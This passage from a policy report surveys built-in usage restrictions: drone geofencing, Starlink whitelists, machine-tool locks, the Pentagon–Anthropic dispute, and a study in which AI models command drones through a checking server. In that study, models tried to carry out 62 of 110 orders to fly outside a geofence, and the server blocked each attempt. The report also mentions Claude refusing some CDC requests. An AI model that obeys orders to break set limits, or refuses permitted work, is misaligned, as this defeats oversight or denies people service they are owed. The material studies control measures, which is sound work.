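| European Union | Warn the pilot and broadcast its identity | National authorities | Some countries were slow to publish usable maps |
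| United States | Broadcast its identity | The FAA publishes one, but drones need not carry it | Many light and older drones do not broadcast |
| India, 2018 to 2021 | Refuse to start without a permit for that flight | A government website | Few drones complied, and the government gave up the rule |
| China | Carry an electronic fence and identify itself | Authorities define the airspace and makers load it | Blocks stop unmodified drones, and people sell bypasses |

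Under a 2019 European Union regulation, most new consumer and commercial drones above 250 grams must have "geo-awareness", meaning they can load a map of restricted zones and alert the pilot when they are about to enter one. They must also warn the pilot when their positioning is too poor for this to work. The regulation doesn't require manufacturers to prevent the drone from entering a restricted zone. They may add a block, but it must not make the flight unsafe, and the drone must tell the pilot when the block takes effect.

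In Europe, a drone's warnings depend on the quality of the map that each country supplies. When DJI switched to official maps in January 2024, it started with countries whose maps met the technical standards, such as Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. During that year, the same drone could give only a warning in one country but block the flight in a neighbouring one.

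In Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, the US FAA said it does not require manufacturers to include geofencing. Its 2021 rule instead requires most drones to broadcast Remote ID, which identifies the drone and gives the location of the pilot's controller. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point rather than the controller's location. The FAA began enforcing the rule against pilots in March 2024.

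The American Remote ID rule requires makers to restrict their own customers. A drone with built-in Remote ID must test its broadcast before each flight, and it must not take off if the test fails. Makers must also design the drone so that the broadcast is difficult to tamper with. These requirements protect the broadcast but don't keep drones away from airports.

Identification helps only if someone uses it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that police forces had limited knowledge of Remote ID and how to use it in an investigation.

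India tried the strictest rule, called "no permission, no take-off", which applied from December 2018 to all but the smallest drones. A pilot applied on a government website, Digital Sky, giving the place and time of the flight. If the application succeeded, the website issued a digitally signed permit, and the drone's firmware checked the signature before starting the motors. The permit also set the boundary the drone had to stay inside.

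This design had an advantage over DJI's because the legal approval and the unlock were the same file, so a pilot could not have one without the other. But the rule applied to nearly every flight in the country, including flights over empty fields, and makers had to adapt their drones to a system that no other country used. Few models complied, and Digital Sky was slow to offer everything the rule depended on. Many people kept flying imported drones that could not read a permit. In January 2020 the government invited owners of non-compliant drones to declare them.

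In August 2021 India replaced the rule, and pilots no longer needed permission to fly below 400 feet in "green zones", which covered most of the country. The government could still bring back the take-off rule, along with tracking and geofencing, if it gave makers at least six months to comply.

China, by contrast, has required civil drones to have an electronic fence and remote identification since June 2024, under a mandatory national standard. Two more standards took effect in May 2026. One requires owners to register under their real names and activate a drone before it can fly, and the other specifies how a drone must identify itself in flight. The Fuzhou test and the police cases showed that the blocks stop ordinary drones but that some pilots buy bypasses.

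### Four days after a collision

On 9 January 2025 a small DJI drone hit a Canadian water bomber that was fighting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The collision damaged the wing and grounded the plane. On 13 January DJI stopped blocking flights in the United States.

The change can't have caused the collision, and it wasn't a response to it. DJI says it had meant to make the change months earlier but delayed it to make sure the update worked. The FAA had banned drones over the fire, and the drone that hit the plane belonged to a series that still had geofencing. But a drone received a new temporary zone only if it was online before the flight.

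The pilot, who later pleaded guilty, had launched the drone from the roof of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage, then lost sight of the drone. Defence lawyers said that the pilot had relied on DJI's geofence and that it had failed. A defendant has an obvious motive for saying this, but if it is true, hard blocks may lead pilots to stop checking whether a flight is legal, because they expect the drone to prevent illegal ones.

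After the update, DJI's apps in the United States showed the FAA's map, and the old restricted zones became enhanced warning zones, where pilots can dismiss the warning. To get the change, pilots had to connect the app to the internet and press "Update".

DJI gave three main reasons for no longer blocking flights. First, aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight, so the pilot should decide whether to take off. Second, official maps now existed, and DJI's own zones did not always match them. Third, the authorities could now enforce the rules themselves using Remote ID, which DJI compares to a licence plate.

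DJI also described GEO as a tool for education and never for enforcement. That description fits the warning zones but not the restricted zones.

DJI also argued that regulators had had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory and had chosen not to. This is true of the United States and the EU, but China, where DJI is based, had made it compulsory seven months earlier. The argument is also partly circular, because Congress had less reason to pass a bill like Schumer's while the largest drone maker was already doing most of what such a bill would require.

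DJI said it saw "no evidence of increased risk" after a year of warning pilots in Europe instead of blocking their flights. It did not cite the number of flights in the formerly restricted zones before and after the change, and without those figures there would be little evidence of whether the risk had increased.

Some people suspected a political motive, because the United States was considering a ban on DJI's products. heise online wrote in *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* that it was unclear whether American import restrictions had played a part. DJI called the suggestion false and dangerous. The company had made the same change in Germany, France and Britain a year earlier, which supports its denial. It is still possible that DJI had also become less willing to do unpaid work for a government that was trying to exclude it.

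### The pilots DJI locked out

Pilots with permission to fly had complained for years that DJI's blocks stopped them. One reason was that DJI's airport zones did not match the FAA's grid of height ceilings. For example, a surveyor might want to photograph a roof 2.5 km beyond the end of a runway, in a grid square where the FAA allowed flights up to 100 feet. The FAA could approve the flight in seconds, but the roof was in a restricted zone on DJI's map, so the surveyor also had to apply to DJI for an unlock and wait.

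An hour's wait is a nuisance for a surveyor, who can usually apply for an unlock the day before, but a fire crew looking for a missing person can't apply in advance. A long-term unlock would have helped a police force that often flew near its local airport, but not when a neighbouring county asked for help or when the force had to borrow a drone.

Pilots who trusted DJI's map could also fly illegally without knowing it if the map showed no zone where the FAA required approval.

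DJI published no figures for how many authorised flights its blocks delayed or prevented, so it is hard to know how serious the problem was. The company could have reduced the delays without removing the blocks. In 2019, Robbins and Wallace recommended that each FAA approval work as an unlock code, much as India's permits did. This would have needed the FAA's cooperation, and DJI would have had to keep maintaining a system that drew complaints and that no American rule required.

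### The critics

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the decision. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), he wrote that there was substantial evidence, gathered over years, that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He was most concerned about pilots who know little about airspace rules. The posts that Engadget quotes don't identify the evidence. The Tampa study found no drones in DJI's restricted zones, which supports his claim but can't prove it.

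A former member of a counter-drone team wrote in Commercial UAV News that the team often saw a DJI drone or its controller being switched off and on again inside protected airspace. This happened "dozens and dozens of times" over the writer's career, though no receiver study had captured it. The pilot was evidently trying to work out why the motors would not start, which gave the team time to send police to find the pilot and explain the rules before the drone took off.

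This is only one person's recollection, but it is direct evidence that the blocks stopped people who were trying to fly. It also shows that a block can help the police as well as the pilot, because it keeps the drone in one place with its radio on. If the drone only displays a warning, the same pilot can dismiss it with a button and take off, and the police then have to deal with a drone in the air.

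The same writer was not alarmed by the change, because counter-drone teams had always needed several kinds of sensor and pilots could already get past DJI's zones with an unlock code or a hack. But they expected more flights in restricted airspace. They also rejected DJI's claim that Remote ID made enforcement much easier, because some Remote ID technology has technical limits and owners of older drones probably often ignore the rule.

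Engadget identified a gap in the law for drones lighter than 250 grams. American rules exempt them from Remote ID when people fly them for recreation, and the pilot can switch it off. DJI's geofence had applied to these drones, but after the update they could fly without being blocked or broadcasting Remote ID. The drone that hit the water bomber was in this weight class, and the FBI expected to need other "investigative means" to find its pilot.

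### A thousand attempts to fly

An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake in the choice between these measures. Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts to fly in a restricted zone. Careless pilots make 700 of them, authorised pilots 290 and hostile pilots 10. Suppose also that:

- A hard block stops 98% of the careless pilots. The rest have an old map or no satellite signal. Four in five authorised pilots get an unlock in time, and eight of the ten hostile pilots have a bypass or a drone without a geofence.
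- A warning persuades 60% of the careless pilots to give up, and nobody else.
- Identification stops no one from taking off. Of the careless pilots, 90% have a drone that broadcasts, as do two of the hostile ones. The police reach half of the unauthorised pilots whose drones broadcast.

| Measure | Careless flights | Authorised flights | Hostile flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 290 | 10 |
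| Hard block | 14 | 232 | 8 |
| Warning | 280 | 290 | 10 |
| Identification | 700, with 315 pilots found | 290 | 10, with 1 pilot found |
| Warning and identification | 280, with 126 pilots found | 290 | 10, with 1 pilot found |

The block prevents 266 more careless flights and 2 more hostile ones than the warning, but it also prevents 58 authorised flights. Ignoring the hostile flights, the block is better unless losing an authorised flight does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as an average careless flight (266 ÷ 58). The block seems clearly better beside a busy runway, where a careless flight could bring down an airliner. The warning may be better in a quiet suburb near a little-used helipad, where most careless flights do no harm and the lost flight might be a search for a missing child.

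The result depends heavily on how quickly pilots can get an unlock. If 99% of the authorised pilots got one in time, the block would stop only about three authorised flights, and the warning would be preferable only if each of those flights mattered about 90 times as much as a careless one. Much of the case against DJI's blocks was about slow unlocks.

None of the measures directly stops many hostile pilots, but a block makes them easier to identify because it leaves fewer other unauthorised flights. With a block, 8 of the 22 unauthorised flights are hostile (36%), compared with 10 of 290 (about 3%) with a warning. A police officer who has seconds to decide whether to jam a drone over a crowd would much prefer to have the block in place.

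The table covers only one round of attempts. Identification may look better over time, because pilots who lose a drone or pay a fine will probably check the map next time, and their friends may too. People learn less from a block, as the drone pilot in the water bomber case perhaps showed.

### Where the blocks remain, and the American ban on new models

DJI's announcements covered the United States, Britain and the EU. China is the clearest case of a country where DJI still blocks flights. Some drones in the United States may also still block them, because DJI changed only "most" of its models there and the change applies only if the owner installed the update.

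By the end of 2025, American policy had turned to where drones come from. On 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that use radio, added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of security risks. The national security finding attached to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) calls drones "inherently dual-use" and warns of attacks and surveillance at the World Cup and the Olympics.

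The listing stops new foreign models from getting the approval they need for import or sale. An FCC fact sheet (2026) explains that shops can still sell models the agency approved earlier and that owners can still fly them. The agency exempted drones on a list of models the Pentagon has cleared and those that meet a "Buy American" standard. It later removed toy drones from the listing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026).

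In July 2026 the FCC proposed two further restrictions. The first would end the import and marketing of previously approved drones from nine companies, including XAG, which makes drones for farms. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) says owners could keep flying them. The second would ban imports of some "military-grade" foreign drones, including those that fly in swarms or have infrared technology. DJI, which sells more than half of all drones in the United States, sued in February over the original ban, according to *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026).

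These rules do not govern what a drone lets its user do. They allow an American drone with no geofence but would bar a new Chinese model that blocked flights near every airport. The ban also lets people keep flying the drones they already own, and DJI's now only warn a careless owner near a runway instead of blocking the flight.

According to Tom's Hardware (2026), the listing would have prevented drones already in use from receiving new software and firmware if the FCC had not issued waivers. In May the FCC (2026) extended the waivers until at least January 2029. Without them, American owners might have been unable to get new firmware maps or fixes for security flaws, such as the Bluetooth flaw that Croatia's computer emergency team reported in August.

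One danger in the security finding is that someone abroad could disable foreign drones "at will via software updates". A maker needs much the same power to enforce a usage restriction against an unwilling owner, so a government that does not trust the maker with that power can hardly rely on the maker's flight blocks to protect its airports.

### Seizures at the World Cup

The men's football World Cup, which ran from 11 June to 19 July 2026, was the largest test so far of enforcement without DJI's blocks. On match days the FAA banned all aircraft, including drones, within three nautical miles of each American stadium and up to 3,000 feet, unless air traffic controllers authorised them. At fan gatherings it banned drones within one nautical mile and up to 1,000 feet. Shepardson (2026), in *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites*, reports that violators could be fined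 up to $100,000, face criminal charges and lose their drones.

A circle with a three-nautical-mile radius covers about 97 square kilometres. Around a city stadium, that area includes tens of thousands of homes. Someone flying a new drone in a back garden 5 km away, out of sight of the stadium, would have been breaking the law.

*FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026) reports that the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter these zones and seized more than 700, or about 44%. The other 900 or so may include drones whose pilots turned back or were never found, and perhaps some that sensors counted more than once. The FBI made several arrests. In Los Angeles, agents seized 59 drones in 39 days. They quickly located pilots on the ground, cited them and took the drones, according to ABC7's *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World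 Cup* (2026).

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said the seizures showed that the government "can actually identify the users". It did find hundreds of pilots, but it had teams waiting at every stadium. Officials would not explain in detail how they tracked the drones, so it is unclear how much Remote ID contributed. The teams may have relied mainly on other sensors.

A pilot in one of these zones had a 44% chance of losing the drone. For a $1,000 drone, that is an expected loss of $440 before any fine, far more than in the earlier cost example, where the police caught one user in 1,000. A pilot who knew the risk would probably have stayed at home, but careless pilots did not know it. The FBI seems to think there were many of them, since it displayed the confiscated drones in the hope that owners would learn the rules.

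DJI's old system was designed to stop these people. It would have kept a drone that had received the temporary restriction on the ground, without an agent having to find its owner. Nobody has published the makes of the 1,600 drones or whether they were online before take-off, so the number it would have stopped is unknown.

### Whether identification can replace prevention

Remote ID and a geofence both run on a machine the owner controls, so an owner can attack them in the same ways. The sellers of RedFly, the pirated DJI app, say it disables both, but the Fuzhou test confirmed only that it defeats the geofence.

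A geofence and Remote ID together give much less protection if one tool can defeat both. Suppose 80% of hostile pilots can defeat a geofence and 80% can silence Remote ID. If each takes a separate tool, and having one doesn't change a pilot's chance of having the other, 64% can defeat both. If a single app does both, 80% can. The second bypass also takes no extra effort, so even a pilot who only wanted to get past the geofence flies unidentified.

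American rules require a drone to stay on the ground if its identification broadcast isn't working, but the firmware enforces this, and an owner who can alter the firmware may be able to remove the check. The FAA avoided deciding where drones should be blocked from flying by requiring identification instead, but it still depends on makers to stop customers from altering the software.

The police do have sensors that a drone's owner can't switch off. Receivers can pick up the radio signals that a manually controlled drone normally exchanges with its pilot, whether or not the drone identifies itself. Radar and cameras can detect a drone that transmits nothing, such as one on a pre-programmed route. If one of these sensors detects a drone with no matching Remote ID broadcast, the missing broadcast is a reason for suspicion. It becomes a stronger reason as Remote ID spreads, because fewer harmless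 drones fly without it.

Such equipment is expensive and needs people to act on what it detects. The FBI could provide both for five weeks at stadiums and fan zones in 11 cities. It could not keep them permanently at every airport, prison and power station, let alone get them to a wildfire within an hour of its start.

Identification also works more slowly than a block. Police with a working broadcast to follow might have reached the pilot who endangered eight airliners at Dallas-Fort Worth in time to prevent some of those encounters, but probably not the first. A fine afterwards may be good enough for a trespass or a breach of privacy, but it would not be for a collision with an airliner.

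Identification can therefore replace a block for pilots who know the rules and fear being caught, as long as someone is monitoring the signals. It works poorly for careless pilots, who don't know there is anything to fear, and it adds little against people with a modified app. A government that wanted to protect runways could require drones to block flights only there, with automatic unlocking for approved flights, and rely on warnings and Remote ID everywhere else. The FAA is instead preparing to let operators of power plants and other critical sites request legal no-fly areas, without requiring drones to block flights in them.

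## Restrictions on equipment used in war

Fines and confiscation may deter hobbyists but have little effect on armies. A maker that wants to keep its products out of a war, or to stop only one side from using them, therefore depends almost entirely on the restriction built into them.

### DJI's zones over Iraq and Syria

In early 2017 the Islamic State group (ISIS) was dropping explosives from modified consumer drones. Gizmodo Australia, citing the Washington Post, puts the toll at 39 Iraqi soldiers in one month. Between 25 and 27 February, DJI added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria, around the time US-backed Iraqi units were attacking ISIS in Mosul. The Syrian zones covered civilian areas as well as airports and air bases, according to IBTimes UK.

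DJI did not say whether a government had asked for the zones. It marked them on its map as "special areas" and told Vice News that its geofencing "was never intended to enforce laws". Vice warned of "no-fly-zone creep" and noted that DJI had not designed the system to fight terrorism.

The zones could stop a drone only if it had received the new map and was still checking it. ISIS was already altering its drones, and that April DroneLife noted that the block was not considered hard to bypass. Aid workers surveying bomb damage were more likely than ISIS to install the update, which would then keep their drones from taking off. Iraqi soldiers who flew DJI drones had the same problem. A fall in ISIS's drone attacks would not have shown that the zones worked, because ISIS was also losing the territory it flew from.

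### Commercial drones in Ukraine

DJI faced the same difficulty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In March, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked the company to stop Russian forces from using its drones. DJI offered to geofence the whole country if the Ukrainian government formally requested it, but warned that the restriction would apply to every DJI drone there. Ukrainian soldiers also relied on these drones, and they had less time than the Russians to prepare a way around the geofence.

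In April 2022 DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, saying it wanted to help ensure its drones were not used in combat. It says it does not market its products for military use. Resellers elsewhere kept supplying both armies, and both now fly commercial drones with the built-in limits removed.

In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. The estimate covers all types of drone and does not show how many had altered software. Even if only one in ten did, Ukrainian workshops would have had to alter the software on about 1,000 replacements a month. Spread over that many drones, the cost of developing a bypass adds almost nothing to the price of each one.

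### Starlink near Crimea

SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite internet service, has had much more control over how armies use its product. Ukrainian forces have depended on Starlink since 2022 to communicate and to control some of their drones. A user needs an account and a terminal, a small dish that connects only where SpaceX has turned on coverage.

In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014, so that sea drones carrying explosives could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, refused, and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off during the attack. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that SpaceX had never turned it on within about 100 km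 of the Crimean coast and that the Ukrainians had not known.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown that same autumn in areas Ukraine was trying to retake, including part of the Kherson region, and that at least 100 terminals lost their connection. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, but its president, Gwynne Shotwell, had openly acknowledged another limit in February 2023. She said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon.

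### The speed limit and whitelist of 2026

By January 2026 Russian forces were fitting attack drones with Starlink terminals. Ukrainian News identifies one model as the BM-35, which has a range of up to 500 km. Many long-range drones fly to coordinates set before launch, but an operator with a satellite link can steer a drone towards a moving target. Fedorov, by then defence minister, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) that these drones were hard to shoot down because they flew low and resisted jamming.

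SpaceX and the Ukrainian government restricted Starlink terminals by speed and by identity to stop Russian drones from using them. SpaceX could not solve the problem by changing its coverage map, because the drones were flying over the same land where Ukrainian soldiers and hospitals used Starlink.

The speed limit came first. According to a blog post by the company Adaptis, users in Ukraine found on 30 January that they lost their connection in fast vehicles, some at 140 to 160 km/h and others at 75 to 100. A drone that stays below 75 km/h needs more than six and a half hours to fly 500 km, which gives air defences far longer to find it, and many winged drones cannot fly that slowly. The limit also cut off people in fast cars, and Fedorov apologised for the inconvenience.

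On 2 February Ukraine's cabinet approved a whitelist of Starlink terminals allowed to connect. SpaceX would disconnect all others in the country. According to The Record, civilians could register at local government offices and businesses could register online, while military units had a separate secure channel and did not have to disclose their account details. The speed limit stayed in place. *Starlink registration*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.net, quotes the defence ministry as saying that authorised terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly.

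Fedorov said that SpaceX had already blocked the Russian terminals by the time the first ones on the list were working. His adviser Serhii Beskrestnov told UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, that Russian assaults had stopped in many areas. Both men were describing the success of their own government's measure during a war, and other things could have slowed the assaults. But it is plausible that units that suddenly lost their main means of communication had to pause.

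The whitelist also wrongly disconnected some Ukrainian units that had not promptly submitted details of terminals they had bought privately. At first the government updated the list only once a day, so a unit that registered in the evening could still be offline the next morning. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that a blocked terminal would work again once its owner registered it.

The whitelist's benefit to Ukraine may also shrink with time. Three weeks after the cabinet's decision, Kolomychenko (2026) argued in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment that the Russian army could replace Starlink. If so, the whitelist did most of its damage in the weeks before Russian units set up other links.

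### Why a network restriction holds better

Once owners remove a drone's no-fly map, they have everything they need to make the forbidden flight. Taking full control of a Starlink terminal does not guarantee a connection, because the terminal still needs SpaceX's satellites to carry its data, and SpaceX decides on its own computers whether to allow that.

SpaceX also has reliable information to decide with. Its satellites have to direct a signal at each terminal, which requires the terminal's location. Russian forces probably registered their accounts in other countries, but every account is in SpaceX's database. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* quotes James, a volunteer in Ukraine who used to build internet infrastructure in the United States, as saying the company knows exactly where its terminals are.

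A class break is therefore much less likely. Somebody who finds a flaw in the terminal can run their own software on it, but that does not add the terminal to the whitelist. Russian forces could instead capture a registered terminal or pay a Ukrainian to register one for them. Each method gives them one connection, which SpaceX can cut off once somebody notices.

A military that uses Starlink depends on SpaceX's decisions and engineering. SpaceX refused a request from Ukraine in 2022 and granted another in 2026, and Ukraine could not overrule it either time. In July 2025, a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units along the front lost their connections. A geofence stored in a drone is easier to circumvent than a restriction enforced through the network, but the drone's maker can't ground the whole fleet overnight if the owners don't install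 updates.

### A computer with no restriction

A network restriction has no effect on a weapon that doesn't need the network. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 km from the front. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap winged model. Wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks contained Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules but no radio antennas.

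Ukrainian investigators say the Russians sent the drone towards the petrol station and its software chose the exact target when it got close, according to DroneXL's summary of a New York Times report. The drone was probably aiming for propane tanks, but it failed to get round a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The module was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code that selected targets. These are much stronger evidence that the software chose the target than the missing antennas are, because a drone without a radio might have been flying to fixed coordinates.

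Ukrainian investigators have found the same module in three other Russian weapons, including a cruise missile, the S-71M Monochrome. DroneXL reports that the missile's module was made in March 2025, while HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* gives October 2025. Either date is about three years after Western governments tightened export controls on Russia.

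Nvidia says it did not sell the modules in Russia and that they are consumer products for civil uses, startups and students. According to HotHardware, American export controls strictly limit the powerful chips used in data centres but do not usually cover small modules like these. A Russian buyer therefore only needs to find a reseller who will ship one.

Nvidia could in principle require each module to contact a server before it runs, but a weapons workshop could complete the check before launch through a company in another country. The server would also have little basis for refusing, since software that finds propane tanks for an attack is much like software that finds them for a safety inspection.

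### Machine tools that lock when moved

Governments have had more success attaching restrictions to the equipment that makes weapons parts. The same computer-controlled machine tool can cut precise metal parts for a car or a guided missile. Japan and the United States restrict exports of these tools, but an approved buyer might resell one to somebody who would not have got a licence.

Some makers therefore fit a relocation detector. Marubeni Citizen-Cincom put one in exported machines from 2001, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*. Mazak later fitted detectors to all its new machines. A machine that has been moved will not restart until its owner gets a new code from Mazak, as American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* explains. DMG Mori, a German-Japanese maker, says it equips all its machines with GPS-based detectors,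 partly in case a customer goes bankrupt and its equipment is sold off.

In this design, the machine locks itself and only the maker can issue the code to unlock it. This suits a machine that weighs several tonnes and may stay in one place for decades, because an honest owner rarely needs a code. But the sensor can trigger wrongly. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns that strong vibration can also stop the machine, so an earthquake or a knock from a forklift could presumably lock one that nobody has moved.

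Owners have objected to the loss of control. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes someone who owned a Mori Seiki milling machine outright but needed the maker's code to restart it after moving it. Mazak's American president acknowledged that some customers might hesitate to buy a machine with a detector.

Nobody has published a success rate for these locks, and there is no record of the machines that smugglers decided not to buy because of them. Foreign machine tools still support Russian arms production. *War Machine* (2024), by the American research group C4ADS, counts dependence on them among the Russian defence industry's greatest vulnerabilities. Ukraine's military intelligence lists DMG Mori's machines among those that Russia uses to make weapons, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

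These machines may have been used without anyone defeating a lock. Some may be too old to have one. In others, the detector responds only when the machine is moved, so a factory that bought its machines legally before the war can switch from civilian to military parts without triggering it.

A maker's own staff can also weaken the control, because an employee who can arrange an unlock can help a buyer get around even a perfect detector. DMG Mori said it had stopped all business in Russia, but an internal investigation in 2023 found that employees there had sold 122 Russian-made machines without authority. The company told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that it had identified three buyers, all civilian companies. In June 2024, *Machines from German company apparently still traded in Russia* (Grothe, 2024) reported that people still seemed to be trading DMG Mori's machines.

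### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A state that buys equipment for its own forces worries instead that the maker will restrict how those forces use it. In 2026 this led to a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

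In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use another law to force it to supply Claude without its usage limits. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

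The government argued that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He was also concerned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to that use. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

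Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Its lawyer argued that a government that did not trust the company could stop buying from it without labelling it a threat to national security.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The company could not see how the department used Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions, which were contractual promises rather than built-in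 usage restrictions. SpaceX could cut off a terminal during a battle, but on this evidence Anthropic had no similar control over a deployed model.

Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term he considered essential, not for its opinions on AI.

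Although there was no kill switch, the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. Similarly, a drone owner who refuses updates keeps control only until the old software is no longer good enough. Training can also create a real restriction. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

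Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority feared an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, which should catch common refusals but could miss one that appears only in rare circumstances. However, the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

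Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as a defence against deliberate and deceptive subversion, not against a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The technology trade group CCIA similarly objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for any commercial firm that works with the military. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

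On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not yet announced a decision.

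## Restrictions on robots and drones commanded by AI models

A person can now fly a drone by typing a request to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) presents DroneServer, a system built for this. When a user asks for, say, a flight 60 metres north and a landing, DroneServer gives the model a list of functions, such as "take off" and "fly to this point". The model replies with the name of a function and the values to use. DroneServer sends that command to the aircraft and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next function.

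An autopilot, which is ordinary control software on the drone, adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second. The AI model never controls them directly. The models in the study typically took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds to reply, so a drone that waited for one to correct its balance would fall.

Models can control robot arms more closely. Some use camera images to set the position of the gripper, or the angle of each joint, one movement at a time. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind divides the work between a reasoning model that plans the steps of a task and another model that turns each step into movements.

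### Three places for a restriction

Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, and a refusal counts as a usage restriction when it limits what the machine's own user can do with it. Engineers can also build restrictions into software that checks the model's commands, or into the machine's hardware and firmware.

| Place | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model declines to fly the drone out of its permitted area | The developer, and anyone able to retrain the model |
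| Software that checks commands | A server rejects a destination outside the geofence | Whoever runs the server |
| Hardware and firmware | The drone stops at the edge of a no-fly zone, or a switch cuts the motors | The maker, and an owner who can alter or replace the part |

A firmware restriction works the same way whoever is in command. A DJI drone with an active no-fly zone would stop at the boundary whether a pilot pushed the sticks or an AI model called a function. Training a model to refuse certain requests is less predictable, because the model can respond differently to the same request.

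### 110 orders to leave the permitted area

Ramos Silva and Burke designed DroneServer to treat the model as an "untrusted commander". Before a command reaches the aircraft, the server checks, among other things, who sent it, how dangerous it is, whether the requested height and speed are within limits, and whether the destination is inside a geofence. If the checking code itself fails, the server blocks the command. The checks add a median delay of 0.12 milliseconds.

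The main test used eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, counting Grok 4.20 twice because it flew both with and without reasoning. Each model flew eight missions five times on each of two simulated autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. One mission ordered the drone to a point 50 km away, outside the fence, and accounted for 110 trials (11 × 5 × 2).

The models declined the order in 48 trials and sent no command. In the other 62 they tried to carry it out, but the server blocked every command that would have taken a drone across the fence, so no drone left the permitted area. The models' refusals alone would have kept the drones inside in only 44% of the trials. Some of those refusals may have had little to do with safety training, since 50 km is further than many small drones can fly.

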